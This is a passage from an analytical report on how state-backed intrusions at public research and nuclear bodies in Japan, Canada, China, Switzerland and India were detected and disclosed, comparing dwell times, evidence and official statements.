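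The timetable of the criminal case seems to have determined when the government made its announcement. Investigators named only JAXA as a victim, so partners of the other 200 or so organisations could not tell from the announcement whether their own documents had been at risk.

The same investigation led the police to a former student from China whom they suspect of trying to buy licences for a Japanese company's antivirus software in November 2016, using an invented firm. They believe someone connected with the Chinese army gave the instructions. The agency does not explain what the software was for, but hackers can use a copy of a victim's antivirus program to adjust their malware until the program no longer detects it.

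### What the intruders took from JAXA

Officials described the losses of 2023 differently over the following months.

| Date | Who spoke | What they said about the loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | Hirokazu Matsuno, government spokesman | The intranet does not handle sensitive information such as rocket and satellite operations | AFP |
| 29 November 2023 | A JAXA official | No leak confirmed so far | Nordot |
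| 29 November 2023 | An unnamed JAXA official | Most of the information was very likely visible to the hackers | Vumetric |
| 21 June 2024 | Masahito Moriyama, science minister | Not aware of any leak of classified information | Jiji Press |
| 5 July 2024 | JAXA | Intruders obtained personal data and information about work with outside organisations | JAXA |

The first three statements appeared on the same day and do not contradict each other. Matsuno was describing the system's purpose. The unnamed official was thinking about the account server and what someone with everyone's passwords could access. The second point was more useful to the public, but the official assurance dominated the headlines.

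JAXA's investigation confirmed the unnamed official's concern. The intruders moved from the VPN to internal servers and computers, where they collected user account details. They then logged in to JAXA's Microsoft 365 service, which holds documents and email on Microsoft's servers. JAXA's president explained a week later that they did this while posing as legitimate users (Yamakawa (2024), in *JAXA President Monthly Press Conference July 2024*). The intruders also used several previously unknown pieces of malware, which JAXA said made the intrusion difficult to detect.

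JAXA confirmed that the intruders obtained information from Microsoft 365, but said only that data on its own servers and computers "may have been breached". It did not explain why it was more certain about the cloud service. A likely reason is that the intruders could not reach Microsoft's logs. A Microsoft team also examined the service and found no further breach. On JAXA's own servers, investigators had to rely on whatever logs those servers had kept while the intruders controlled them.

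JAXA has published no figures and has withheld details of the stolen information, citing its relationship with the third parties concerned. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers hijack high-level accounts and sensitive data of JAXA’s execs* repeats the Asahi newspaper's figures from JAXA's internal investigation. According to these figures, the intruders took personal data on about 5,000 people, nearly everyone whose details were on the network. They also gained control of roughly 200 accounts, including those of about five directors, one of them the president. Jiji's sources said the leak might include communications with companies such as Toyota, with which JAXA had confidentiality agreements.

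JAXA's original assurance held only in the narrowest sense. The agency still maintains that the compromised systems did not handle sensitive information on rocket and satellite operations, and nothing published contradicts this. But a company that had sent JAXA confidential documents would reasonably call those sensitive too. *JAXA Hacking Risks Not Just Japan But Its Security Partners* (2024), an editorial in JAPAN Forward, made a similar objection and warned that foreign partners such as NASA might hesitate to work with JAXA. JAXA had told the affected people and partners directly by the time it published its findings, but the public waited about nine months from the October warning for confirmation that anything had leaked.

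### JAXA's detections in 2024

JAXA reported several more intrusions after the warning, starting in January 2024 and again aimed at VPN devices. Some used zero-day flaws, which attackers exploit before a fix is available. JAXA said that it detected these intrusions while strengthening its monitoring and that no information leaked. If so, JAXA, which had earlier missed an intruder for months, was finding intruders itself within about three months of the warning. Better monitoring evidently helped, even against flaws that had no fix yet.

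JAXA's account of the renewed intrusions starts in January 2024, but Jiji's sources said they began in autumn 2023, and AP reported that the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshimasa Hayashi, spoke of attacks since late that year. JAXA may have left out an earlier intrusion, or the other dates may be imprecise. In November 2023, JAXA also said it had not confirmed any leak, but its investigators later found one. Its assurance about the renewed intrusions is stronger because by then it was monitoring its internal traffic more closely, but it has not published the supporting evidence.

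### The Meteorological Research Institute's email

The Meteorological Research Institute belongs to the Japan Meteorological Agency, the national weather service. On 4 August 2023 the two bodies announced that outsiders had accessed equipment that handles their email. The intruders had used a zero-day flaw. Messages the two bodies received between early June 2022 and late May 2023 might have leaked, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Potential JMA/MRI email security breach* (2023).

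The agency did not say who discovered the intrusion, and no other public account settles it. The announcement links the access to exploitation of the flaw overseas, which hints at an outside warning, since the manufacturer or a government agency would have been well placed to connect this breach with attacks in other countries. But the institute or its parent agency could equally have found the intruder first and learned of the foreign attacks afterwards.

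The period given ends in late May, which suggests that the two bodies blocked the access around then. They would then have taken some ten weeks to tell the public. That is slower than JAXA's disclosure, but they made the announcement themselves, promised to contact affected correspondents, and gave the outer limits of the exposure, which JAXA has never done. Their statement still covers only what might have leaked. The window of almost exactly a year could be the intruder's actual stay or the longest period that the agency could not rule out.

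Japan's central cyber agency, NISC, was no better at detecting intruders. Hackers had been inside it for up to nine months, AFP reported, citing an August 2023 Financial Times article.

### The nuclear regulator finds its own intruder

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which inspects nuclear plants and is not a research institute, published an unusually precise account of an intrusion it apparently detected itself. On 26 October 2020 it noticed suspicious traffic, found traces of an intruder on some of its servers and cut the system off from the outside. NISC later helped with the investigation. The regulator's secretariat (2021) mentions no outside warning in *不正アクセス事案に関する報告（最終報告）* ("Report on the unauthorised access case: final report").

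The intruders had entered through a VPN flaw in August or September 2019 and stolen the login details of staff and contractors. They used these to look around the system in September 2019 and March 2020, then returned in October 2020 and took data. The dwell time was therefore thirteen to fifteen months, several times JAXA's if the intruders entered JAXA in June.

Nobody noticed the two earlier visits, when the intruders were only exploring. The regulator detected the traffic in the same month as the theft, perhaps because copying data out produced more noticeable connections, but apparently too late to prevent the loss.

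Even with such recent evidence, investigators could not identify what had been taken, though they thought it might have been server configuration files and login details. They found no sign that staff documents had leaked "within the range" that they could examine retrospectively. JAXA and KAERI might usefully have added the same qualification to their own assurances. Information on the physical protection of nuclear material was on a completely separate network, which the intruders did not reach.

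Cutting the connection disrupted work for months. Staff got a remote-working service back in January 2021 and a temporary email service in March, but the regulator put off full restoration until a replacement system was ready, which it expected in January 2022. An institute that disconnects its systems for this long cannot easily hide the breach from its staff or from people trying to email them.

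### The active cyber defence law of 2025

JAPAN Forward's editorial used the JAXA case to argue for "active cyber defence", in which the state acts against attackers before they do damage. In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law along these lines, which the government planned to bring fully into force by 2027. The law allows the government to obtain and analyse technical data, such as network addresses, about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, without reading the messages. It also allows the police and the military to enter and disable servers used in attacks, and requires operators of critical infrastructure to report intrusions.

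The law makes it more likely that the government will be the first to detect an attack like the one on JAXA. In 2023 the police probably needed a lead from a seized server, another victim or a foreign partner. Analysts who know that a foreign server belongs to MirrorFace can search network operators' data for every Japanese address that exchanges traffic with it. This is similar to what KISTI's centre does for South Korean institutes, but on a national scale.

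Analysts could still miss an intrusion. They would need to know, or guess, that the server is hostile. The collection powers also exclude traffic that stays inside Japan, where police have disabled attackers' command servers. The collected data might include an attacker's connection from abroad to such a server, but not the server's connection to the institute. Someone who logs in to Microsoft 365 with a stolen password may never connect to the institute's network.

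JAXA and the weather institute would see no more of their own networks than before. The duty to report intrusions is of limited help with detection, since operators can only report intrusions they know about. If government analysts spot an intruder at an institute, someone still has to decide how soon to tell the institute, which may be harder when the warning would reveal which of the attackers' servers the government is watching.

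## Governments that announce the breach themselves: Canada in 2014 and China in 2025

Canadian government analysts were watching network traffic for foreign hackers more than a decade before Japan passed its law. In the summer of 2014 they found an intruder at the National Research Council (NRC), the country's main public science and technology body. Unlike KAERI, which at first denied its breach, the Canadian government announced this one itself within six weeks and blamed China. In October 2025 China's government accused the United States of hacking the institute that keeps Beijing Time. Both governments named a culprit immediately but said much less about how the intrusions were detected.

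### How Canada's signals agency found the intruder

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) collects foreign intelligence for Canada and also protects government networks. The fullest account of its part in the NRC case is *Part III*, a chapter of a report by the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP, 2022). The committee tabled the report in February 2022, seven and a half years after the announcement.

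CSE places sensors at the gateways where government networks join the internet to collect traffic, including the content of emails. Like a network operator, CSE can compare traffic across many organisations. It can also check the traffic against foreign intelligence, so it may identify a malicious connection that looks ordinary to the institute. In 2010 CSE put sensors on the Secure Channel Network, which dozens of government bodies shared, and almost immediately discovered Chinese state hackers in the finance department and the Treasury Board Secretariat.

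The NRC was not on that network, and NSICOP reports that CSE's sensors could not observe what the intruders did at the NRC. CSE still discovered the breach on 18 June 2014, but the committee does not explain how. The intruders used their access to the NRC to get into other government organisations, some of which presumably had sensors, so CSE may have detected them there. CSE may also have been tracking the hackers abroad as part of its intelligence work.

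CSE then installed software on the NRC's computers to record suspicious activity and send the data back for analysis. It had never used these host-based sensors outside its own network. CSE needs the owner's consent to install them, so the NRC's managers must have known about the breach by then, but when CSE told them is not public.

### The announcement of 29 July 2014

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2014) announced the breach 41 days after CSE discovered it. It said that CSE had "detected and confirmed" an intrusion by "a highly sophisticated Chinese state-sponsored actor", and that the NRC's network was now cut off from the rest of the government. According to Radio Canada International's *Major Chinese cyber attack on Canadian research*, Canada had never openly blamed China for a hack before. The Chinese embassy called the allegation groundless.

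Other officials had known for some days. *Chinese cyberattack infiltrated system holding personal data* (Janus, 2014) reported that the privacy commissioner first heard of a breach on 23 July and learned on 28 July that the intruders had reached personal data. Officials decided the same day to shut down the NRC's computers completely, according to Nextgov's *Canada Research Agency Goes Offline to Stop Chinese Infection* (2014). A large research body cannot switch off its network for long without giving its staff and clients a reason, so the government probably had to announce something that week, though it could have done so without mentioning China.

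Nextgov also reported that the hackers had been trying to find their way around the NRC's computers "for the past month". They must have been in the network longer than that, since CSE had known about them for almost six weeks. The month may be the period in which officials were watching them. If so, the intruders kept working well after they were detected, and officials spent part of the delay before disclosure observing them.

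The announcement did not give the date of entry or describe what was missing. Global News' *Chinese hackers hit NRC computers, network shut down* reports that the NRC declined to say more, citing security and confidentiality. The NRC's president did say that any information in the system might have been compromised, including data about employees and clients. This was more candid than saying the NRC had no evidence of a loss, and it gave partners a reason to check what they had shared.

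The Canadian government said it had no evidence of "data compromises" on its broader network. NSICOP later disclosed that the intruders had used the NRC to infiltrate a number of government organisations. These statements can both be true if the intruders got into those organisations without taking anything, or if investigators found the evidence only after 29 July. But a reader in 2014 would have concluded that the intrusion was limited to the NRC.

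### What Canadians learned afterwards

The size of the theft became public only with the parliamentary report. The intruders had got in by sending NRC staff spear phishing emails (fraudulent messages written for particular recipients) and had stolen more than 40,000 files. These included advanced research and the confidential business information of companies that worked with the NRC. CKPG Today's *Security committee finds gaps in federal cyberdefences* presented the figure as new.

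NSICOP does not explain how investigators arrived at 40,000. CSE's host-based sensors could have counted files taken after they were installed, but investigators would have needed the NRC's own logs or traces left by the intruders to count anything taken earlier. The figure may therefore be a minimum. The public version of the report also blacks out the date when CSE believed the intruders became active, so the dwell time is still secret.

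In 2014 the NRC expected to build a secure network in about a year, but the work took several. Government slides obtained by the *Globe and Mail* in 2017 put the cost of the attack at "100s of millions of dollars". Jackson, in *NRC hack cost Ottawa 'hundreds of millions,' Globe reports*, explains that this was an estimate of what a total compromise of several departments could cost, including lost productivity, and that officials were vague about the calculation. NSICOP puts the cost of dealing with the attack at over 100 million dollars. The committee's figure is safer to use because it refers to the attack that took place.

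Malone (2026), in *Internal briefing says Canada's National Research Council remains exposed*, reports that a briefing warned of further high-risk attacks even after the rebuilding. Journalists had to obtain that briefing too.

### The attack on China's timekeepers

The National Time Service Center in Xi'an is a research institute that generates China's standard time, which telecommunications, finance and navigation depend on. On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking the center since 2022. The same day CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, published a technical account with far more detail than Canada released.

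By this account, the attackers first broke into the phones of more than ten employees through a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand that the ministry did not name (Fortune, 2025). CNCERT links the phone attacks to a campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation in 2023. One of the phones belonged to a network administrator, and the attackers took the login details for an office computer from it.

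The first two columns below summarise CNCERT's chronology. The third is an inference about what the centre's staff might have noticed.

| Period | What the attackers did, according to CNCERT | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2022 to 11 April 2023 | Took messages, photos, contacts and locations from staff phones | Very little on the centre's network |
| 11 April to 3 August 2023 | Logged in to the office computer more than 80 times through an anonymising network | Logins from unfamiliar addresses, often in the early hours |
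| 3 August 2023 to 24 March 2024 | Ran an early version of a new tool on the network administrator's computer, then erased its traces | Antivirus software switched off before each session |
| March to April 2024 | Installed improved tools that sent data through four layers of encryption | Encrypted connections to unknown foreign servers |
| May to July 2024 | Moved on to an authentication server and a firewall, and copied data | Unusual connections from the administrator's computer |

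For almost eight months, the attackers had to turn off the antivirus software remotely each time they launched their tool. This left records, some of which CNCERT includes in its account. As with KINAC's firewall log, apparently nobody acted on the evidence.

CNCERT does not say who discovered the intrusion or when, but the ministry's description of its own role suggests that the ministry or another agency may well have notified the centre. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* quotes a state newspaper's statement that the security authorities secured evidence, guided the centre's investigation and cut off the attack. The centre would have needed less guidance if it had found the intruder itself.

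The date of detection is harder to infer. CNCERT shows a packet of stolen data that it dates to 13 June 2024. Attackers who erase their traces rarely leave such data behind, so someone may have been recording the traffic by then, either because investigators were already watching or because the centre stored traffic routinely. The last activity in the chronology is on 13 July 2024. If detection came around then, the attackers had been using the office computer for about fifteen months, and the public waited another fifteen to hear of it. If investigators worked everything out from old records in 2025, more time passed before detection and less between detection and disclosure.

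CNCERT describes several kinds of stolen data but does not say how much was taken. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) lists power cuts, financial disruption and failed space launches among the results an attack could have had. None of these happened, and CNCERT describes the move against the centre's navigation timing system as an attempt.

### What outsiders can check

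An NSA official told The Record that the agency "does not confirm nor deny" such allegations. This is its standard position and is no evidence either way.

The centre is a plausible target because its work has military uses. The Record compares it with the US Naval Observatory, which keeps time for the American armed forces. CNCERT also published material that others could examine, including the addresses of some of the servers used to control the attack. The Record first reported that China had offered no evidence, then issued a correction.

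The evidence that the NSA was responsible is weaker. CNCERT argues that one of the tools closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, in its design and code. A specialist with copies of both could test this. But a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz online in 2017, so someone else could have reworked it. A server address shows where a connection led but doesn't identify who rented the machine. China holds the logs and captured traffic, and no foreign government or private security company has supported its accusation. By contrast, agencies from more than a dozen countries had jointly accused three Chinese companies of espionage in August 2025.

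The two Chinese bodies also differ slightly on dates. The ministry dates the first phone attack to 25 March 2022 and the first use of stolen logins to 18 April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025). CNCERT gives 24 March 2022 and 11 April 2023. The differences are too small to discredit either statement, but they are odd because both statements came out on the same morning.

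On the published evidence, an intrusion roughly like the one China described probably took place, and the NSA is a reasonable suspect. Canada gave less technical evidence for its accusation in 2014 than China did in 2025. People who believed Canada's accusation were mostly trusting CSE. A later parliamentary report gave the details more independent support, but it still relied on information from Canadian agencies.

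### The supercomputing centre in Tianjin

In February 2026 a seller offered data from another Chinese institution, the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which runs calculations for more than 6,000 clients, including defence bodies. An account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram on 6 February and claimed to have more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes). Yee reported for CNN, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, that several experts thought the leak was genuine on first assessment, but CNN could not verify where the data came from.

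The seller's samples are the best evidence. They include screenshots of internal directories, weapons simulations and a test report marked secret for ten years. NetAskari examined them in *China's massive data leak of military secrets* and judged that at least this part of the data was real. The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of what the seller claimed to have.

The claimed total is doubtful. The supposed hacker said the copying took about six months, which would mean about 55 terabytes a day, or around five gigabits per second continuously. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told CNN that spreading the data across many receiving servers made an alarm less likely. That would disguise each transfer, but all the data would still have passed through the centre's connections. NetAskari thought someone would eventually have noticed, and suspected help from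 an insider. Others doubted the whole story. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes a malware archivist who had never heard of FlamingChina and wondered who would pay to store so much data.

CNN asked China's science ministry and its internet regulator for comment, and neither had responded publicly by 9 April. The next day, Fliegerfaust, an aviation site, found no warning on the centre's notices page, but the newest entry there was from June 2023, so the centre probably wouldn't have posted one there in any case. Some data very likely leaked from the centre or one of its clients. It is unknown whether hackers took everything the centre held, and the only party to comment on this was trying to sell the files. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* that Japan's RIKEN institute, by contrast,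 acknowledged a breach of Fugaku, though it did not know what had left the network.

### Do states publish when an accusation serves them?

Western commentators suspect that China publicises American hacking to deflect criticism of its own, and the timing fits. The ministry made its accusation two months after the joint statement about the three Chinese companies, and at least fifteen months after the last activity it could date. China had already accused the United States of hacking a university in 2022 and earthquake monitoring equipment in 2023. If the ministry had mainly wanted to warn other institutes about the attackers' servers, it would have done better to publish the addresses while they were in use, but the newest on CNCERT's list dates from May 2024.

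Diplomatic advantage is a less likely motive for Canada's announcement in 2014. The foreign minister was in Beijing that day, preparing a visit by the prime minister, and had to raise the matter with his hosts. The accusation did help at home, because a "highly sophisticated" state attacker sounds like an opponent no institute could have stopped. The parliamentary report, however, describes fraudulent emails and a network outside the government's own defences.

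Spy agencies tend to name a suspect when they announce a breach, but this does not prove a political motive. An agency that found the intrusion by following a known group of hackers had a suspect from the start, whereas an institute that notices odd traffic on its own network may never identify one. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department likewise named a Chinese company in August 2026 when it described intrusions at NASA and other federal bodies.

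Government announcements are a poor guide to how often institutes lose data, because governments leave some cases out. NSICOP describes state-backed intrusions at Canada's defence department in 2017 and at an unnamed state-owned corporation in 2020, but the public version of its report names neither state. In 2014, attackers twice flooded the NRC's time service with traffic. An internal memo blamed "the Chinese" for at least one incident, but the public found out through a records request, according to CTV News' *Cyberattacks on National Research Council tried to beat the clock*. Those attacks were minor and no data was lost, so the government's silence about them proves little by itself. Still, Canada evidently does not announce every state attack it attributes, and China has publicised the intrusion it could blame on the NSA while saying nothing about Tianjin.

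### The case for saying less

Intelligence agencies reasonably reply that an intruder who learns exactly when the defenders noticed something can look up what he was doing that day and work out which server or tool gave him away. If the tip came from an intercepted message or an informant, the agency may lose that source too, and with it the ability to see hackers who are still inside other victims' networks. An announcement also tends to end any monitoring of the intruder at the institute itself.

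CNCERT's chronology gives some support to this. Kaspersky made Operation Triangulation public at the start of June 2023. Until then the attackers had relied on stolen logins, and on 3 August they began installing new tools at the time centre. Publicity may have prompted the change, but they could already have been planning it. They stayed for another year, so the exposure did not drive them out, and it may have made them harder to detect.

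Public accusations also don't seem to discourage spies much. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied US responses to state cyber espionage and found that the responses had little effect on the adversary's behaviour, except after the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management in 2015. A government that reveals a source in the hope of deterrence will probably lose more than it gains.

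This argument justifies withholding the method of detection much better than it justifies withholding the extent of the loss. The intruders at the NRC already knew which files they had taken, so telling the public about 40,000 of them in 2014 would have shown the intruders little except how accurately investigators had counted. The case for withholding the date of entry is stronger, because the date would show the hackers how far back CSE's evidence goes. But a company that sent the NRC confidential designs in 2012 needs that date to judge whether the intruders could have read them, and more than a decade later the company still does not have it.

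## Warnings from abroad: Switzerland in 2016 and India in 2019

In May 2016 the Swiss government published how far back its evidence of an intrusion at RUAG went and how much data had left the company's network each day. Canada had withheld this kind of detail two years earlier. RUAG is an arms and technology company whose products range from ammunition to satellite equipment. It is not a research institute, but the Swiss state owns all its shares, and few breaches of a public body are as well documented. The Swiss learned of the breach from a tip that probably came from a foreign intelligence service. In September 2019 India's space agency and the operator of its nuclear power plants received a warning that reportedly began with an American company, and both said much less about it.

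### The tip of December 2015

In early December 2015 Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service received a tip that someone might be attacking RUAG's computers, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht GPK 2016* (2017) ("Annual report of the oversight committees, 2016"). The service contacted the company immediately. Specialists from GovCERT, the government's computer emergency team, needed another month and a half to prove there was malware on the network.

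The annual report does not identify who gave the tip. According to Swissinfo's *Hackers target Swiss defence ministry*, Alex Kuprecht, who headed the parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence service, told the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that it came from a foreign intelligence service. Kuprecht was well placed to know, because the delegation had been questioning ministers and officials about the case since February. GovCERT's technical report, *APT Case RUAG* (2016), credits the detection to an exchange of findings with partner organisations, many of them elsewhere in Europe. That would also fit a tip from another country's emergency team. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the tip came from abroad, but the country is not public.

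Someone abroad had recognised the intrusion by early December 2015 at the latest, although some press accounts date the discovery to January 2016, when GovCERT confirmed the malware.

In principle, RUAG could have found the malware without the tip. It belonged to Turla, a family of spying programs that had been in use for years. The government had long been sending operators of critical infrastructure, including RUAG, technical indicators they could use to search their own systems for Turla. The Swiss Parliament's *Standortbestimmung* (2018) ("Taking stock"), the result of a later inquiry, records the government's view that the companies were responsible for using these indicators. RUAG denied that it had ignored them. The denial may be true, since intruders change their servers and rewrite their programs, and a search for old indicators will then find nothing. The tip was more useful than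 the indicators because it named RUAG, which gave the company a reason to keep looking when a first search found nothing.

### An entry date nobody could establish

RUAG's logs went back to September 2014, and the oldest entries already showed infected computers contacting the attackers' servers. The intruders had therefore got in that month or earlier, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Swiss Attack Conducted by Patient and Sophisticated Hackers* gives September 2014 as the date of the original infection. The dwell time was about fifteen months or more. RUAG had reinstalled many of the suspicious machines before GovCERT examined the case, which destroyed evidence of how the intruders got in.

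RUAG's logs were nevertheless unusually good. If the company had kept them for only 90 days, the period Mandiant calls standard, the logs available at the time of the tip would have started in early September 2015. Investigators would have found three months of heavy copying and might well have concluded that the intrusion was three months old. GovCERT.ch recommends keeping the logs of the most important gateways for at least two years.

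### Twenty-three gigabytes

Computers at RUAG reached the web through a proxy, a server that forwards each request and records its time, destination and size. GovCERT added up the data in requests to servers it knew the attackers were using, and the total was about 23 gigabytes. Very little data went out in the first eight months, while the intruders collected passwords and moved from machine to machine. The busiest period was September to December 2015, and on the worst days nearly one gigabyte went out.

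These figures measure traffic, so the quantity of stolen documents could be higher or lower. The total includes routine status messages from the malware and files that the intruders sent more than once, which inflate it. But the intruders usually compressed files before sending them, so the originals were larger, and GovCERT acknowledged that it might not have identified every server.

A gigabyte a day would hardly stand out at a company with more than 8,000 employees, and the destinations looked harmless. Most were legitimate websites that the attackers had hacked. Judging by their addresses, they included the sites of an Austrian undertaker, a German fireworks business and a Swiss school for hunting horn players. An analyst who noticed the traffic would have needed some other reason to distrust those sites.

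The proxy log recorded the size of each transfer but not the content of the files. Only a wiretap, a device that copies the traffic, could have captured that, and nobody had installed one before the intrusion was discovered. The content of everything sent before then could therefore not be recovered.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the proxy log also did not record which internal computer had made each request, so investigators could not search in depth in December 2015. That may explain why it took a month and a half to find proof. Even a complete log would have led them to only some of the infected machines, because most passed stolen data to a few others inside the network, and only those few communicated with the outside.

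### What the 23 gigabytes contained

Investigators could trace the loss to particular directories on RUAG's systems but could not list the stolen files. A government security group reported in August 2016 that the loss was significant but could not be assessed exactly. The defence ministry gave parliament more detail in June 2017 but still concluded that nobody could determine the extent of the theft.

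RUAG and the ministry also disagreed about how to judge the severity of the incident. RUAG pointed mainly to the modest volume of data involved. The ministry replied that the importance of the data mattered more than the amount, and the parliamentary committee agreed, calling the incident serious. The committee was surely right, because some of an organisation's most sensitive records take up very little space.

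A defence ministry statement, which MQ's *Findings* (2016) reproduces, said the stolen data very probably included the federal staff directory but contained no private personal details. Swissinfo's *Paper claims special forces unit exposed by hack* reports that the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag claimed the hackers had obtained personal data on members of DRA10, a secret army unit that operates abroad. The two claims may not conflict, because a name and a work address are not especially private for most civil servants but could be enough to expose a member of a secret unit.

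The government had difficulty getting evidence from RUAG even though the state owned the company. RUAG at first withheld some of the information the ministry wanted, saying that it had promised other parties confidentiality and needed a procedure for showing their documents to officials. The ministry also found that it had no legal power to demand progress reports on RUAG's security programme, so it had to ask the cabinet to require them. A ministry that owns a research institute could face the same difficulty if the institute holds confidential documents from industrial partners.

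### How the press set the date

Much of the Swiss state knew about the breach before the public did. The dates below come from the Swiss Parliament's annual report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early December 2015 | The intelligence service receives the tip and contacts RUAG |
| Mid-January 2016 | GovCERT proves that malware is present |
| 25 January | Federal prosecutors open a criminal case |
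| 28 January | The defence minister informs the parliamentary delegation |
| 23 February | The delegation urges the cabinet to prepare to inform the public |
| 23 March | The cabinet adopts 14 countermeasures in a secret decision |
| 14 April | The delegation repeats its objections to the secrecy |
| 20 April | The cabinet lowers the classification of the measures from secret to confidential |
| 4 May | Newspapers report the breach in detail, and the cabinet and the delegation issue statements they had already prepared |

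Disclosure was delayed by about five months. The cabinet had a statement ready, so it evidently expected to make an announcement at some point, but press reports determined the date. The delegation objected to the secrecy on democratic grounds, and also because it thought secrecy was hindering a systematic response to the problems the breach had exposed.

The delay was meant to let investigators keep watching the intruders inside RUAG's network, as they had since January. The Swiss authorities said that the press reports made this monitoring useless, according to SecurityWeek's *Attack on Swiss Defense Firm Linked to Turla Cyberspies*. The wiretap was finally showing investigators the content of outgoing traffic, which they had no other way to see. Outsiders cannot know how much they would have learned from a fourth or fifth month of monitoring.

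Publicity did bring one clear benefit. A week after the newspaper reports, the cabinet ordered a public technical report. GovCERT released it on 23 May with the attackers' server addresses and the digital fingerprints of their malware, so any organisation could search its own logs for them. The attackers could read the list too, but they already knew from the newspapers that they had been detected.

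The Swiss did not name a culprit. GovCERT considered it nearly impossible to find enough proof, although newspapers blamed Russia and security companies link Turla to it. Der Bund (2018) reported that federal prosecutors suspended their case in August 2018, after two and a half years, because they could not identify the hackers. Canada and China each named a state but withheld much of what their investigators knew about the intrusion. Switzerland disclosed much more about how its intrusion happened, and its account was more useful to other potential victims.

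### The Indian warnings of September 2019

The state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India (NPCIL), under the Department of Atomic Energy, runs India's largest nuclear power station, the Kudankulam plant in Tamil Nadu. Pukhraj Singh, a security analyst who had worked for India's signals intelligence agency, says he told the national cyber security coordinator on 3 September 2019 that intruders had compromised the plant's office network (BloombergQuint, *Kudankulam Cyber Attack Did Happen, Says NPCIL A Day After Denial*, 2019). NPCIL later said that CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, alerted it on 4 September.

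The Wire's *Along With Kudankulam, ISRO Also Warned About Cyber Security Breach* summarises an Indian Express report that traced the warning to a security company based in the United States. According to that report, the company had found that an intruder had breached "domain controllers", and the alert went to both NPCIL and the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) on 4 September. A domain controller is an account server like the one intruders reached at JAXA.

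These accounts are consistent if the company discovered the malware, Singh told the coordinator and CERT-In informed NPCIL the next day, but no official has confirmed that sequence. Officials credited only CERT-In, and World Nuclear News' *Kudankulam cyberattack no threat to plant operations, minister confirms* describes it as having discovered the malware. NPCIL said only that CERT-In conveyed the matter "when it was noticed by them", which could mean that someone else had pointed it out to CERT-In. Singh's date also puts an outsider a day ahead of CERT-In. The American origin is plausible but less certain than the foreign origin of the Swiss tip, because only one newspaper reported it. If that report is right, the source was a private company, not a government.

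The date of entry is not public. *Malware Attack on Administrative Systems at India's Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant* (Ikeda, 2019) dates the attack to 4 September, but that is the day of the warning. An intruder who had already taken over a domain controller by then had probably been in the network for some time.

NPCIL said that specialists from the atomic energy department investigated immediately. Unnamed sources told The Federal (*A day after reports of cyber attack*, 2019) that a team of experts visited the plant in late September, about three weeks after the warning. The specialists may have begun remotely, but if they did not, the intruders had those weeks to continue or to remove traces of the intrusion.

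### A malware sample and a denial

According to *Cyberattack Hits Indian Nuclear Plant* (Robbins, 2019), reports that hackers had got into Kudankulam appeared on Twitter on 27 October. The next day Singh tweeted, "So, it's public now", and added that he had notified the government long before.

A copy of the malware, a program called Dtrack, had reportedly become public. Researchers and victims upload suspicious files to shared online databases, where many antivirus programs check them and other researchers can examine them. Malware adapted to one victim may contain the names of that victim's computers or accounts, which it needs to move around the network. The sample is said to have contained such details from Kudankulam, so anyone who opened it could work out where it had been. It is unclear who uploaded it. An employee or investigator who submits a file to find out whether it is dangerous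 can unintentionally disclose a breach.

The plant's information officer, R. Ramadoss, responded within hours of Singh's post, as The Week's *Braving the breach* (2019) recounts. He said in a statement that the control systems were not connected to the internet and that an attack on them was "not possible". He neither confirmed nor denied Singh's allegation that there was malware in the office network. Most newspapers understandably took the statement as a denial of the whole story.

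On 30 October, a day after the denial by Robbins' dating, NPCIL admitted that malware had been found in its system. It said the infected computer belonged to a user on the administrative network, which was separate from the critical internal network, and that plant systems were unaffected. The Wire (2019) noted that the release did not name Kudankulam. KAERI had taken longer to retract its denial, and did so only after a lawmaker demanded documents. In NPCIL's case, outsiders could inspect a file for themselves, which probably made the denial harder to maintain.

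NPCIL disclosed the intrusion about eight weeks after the warning. It had known for all but perhaps a day of that time, and nothing suggests that it would have disclosed it without the posts on Twitter.

The admission did not make clear what, if anything, had been stolen. NPCIL described one infected computer, whereas Singh and the American company described control of a domain controller, which would expose every account on the office network. The official statement dealt with the safety of the plant and did not mention stolen data. Ikeda thought the attackers, whom analysts suspected of working for North Korea, might have taken sensitive information. On 4 November the plant called its critical systems "impossible to hack", according to Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019). A minister later told parliament that the infection had been limited to the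 administrative network, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Kudankulam cyberattack posed no real threat* reports. These statements addressed the fear of sabotage, but a supplier could not learn from them whether its contracts or drawings were on the office network and whether anyone had copied them.

### ISRO's silence

ISRO acknowledged nothing at the time and, according to The Quint, did not answer the Indian Express's questions. The Quint also relays the newspaper's claim that a team from several agencies started work at ISRO about 100 hours before the Chandrayaan-2 mission tried to land on the Moon in the early hours of 7 September. That would have been the night of 2 September, before any of the reported warnings, so the figure is probably imprecise or somebody knew sooner than the other accounts suggest.

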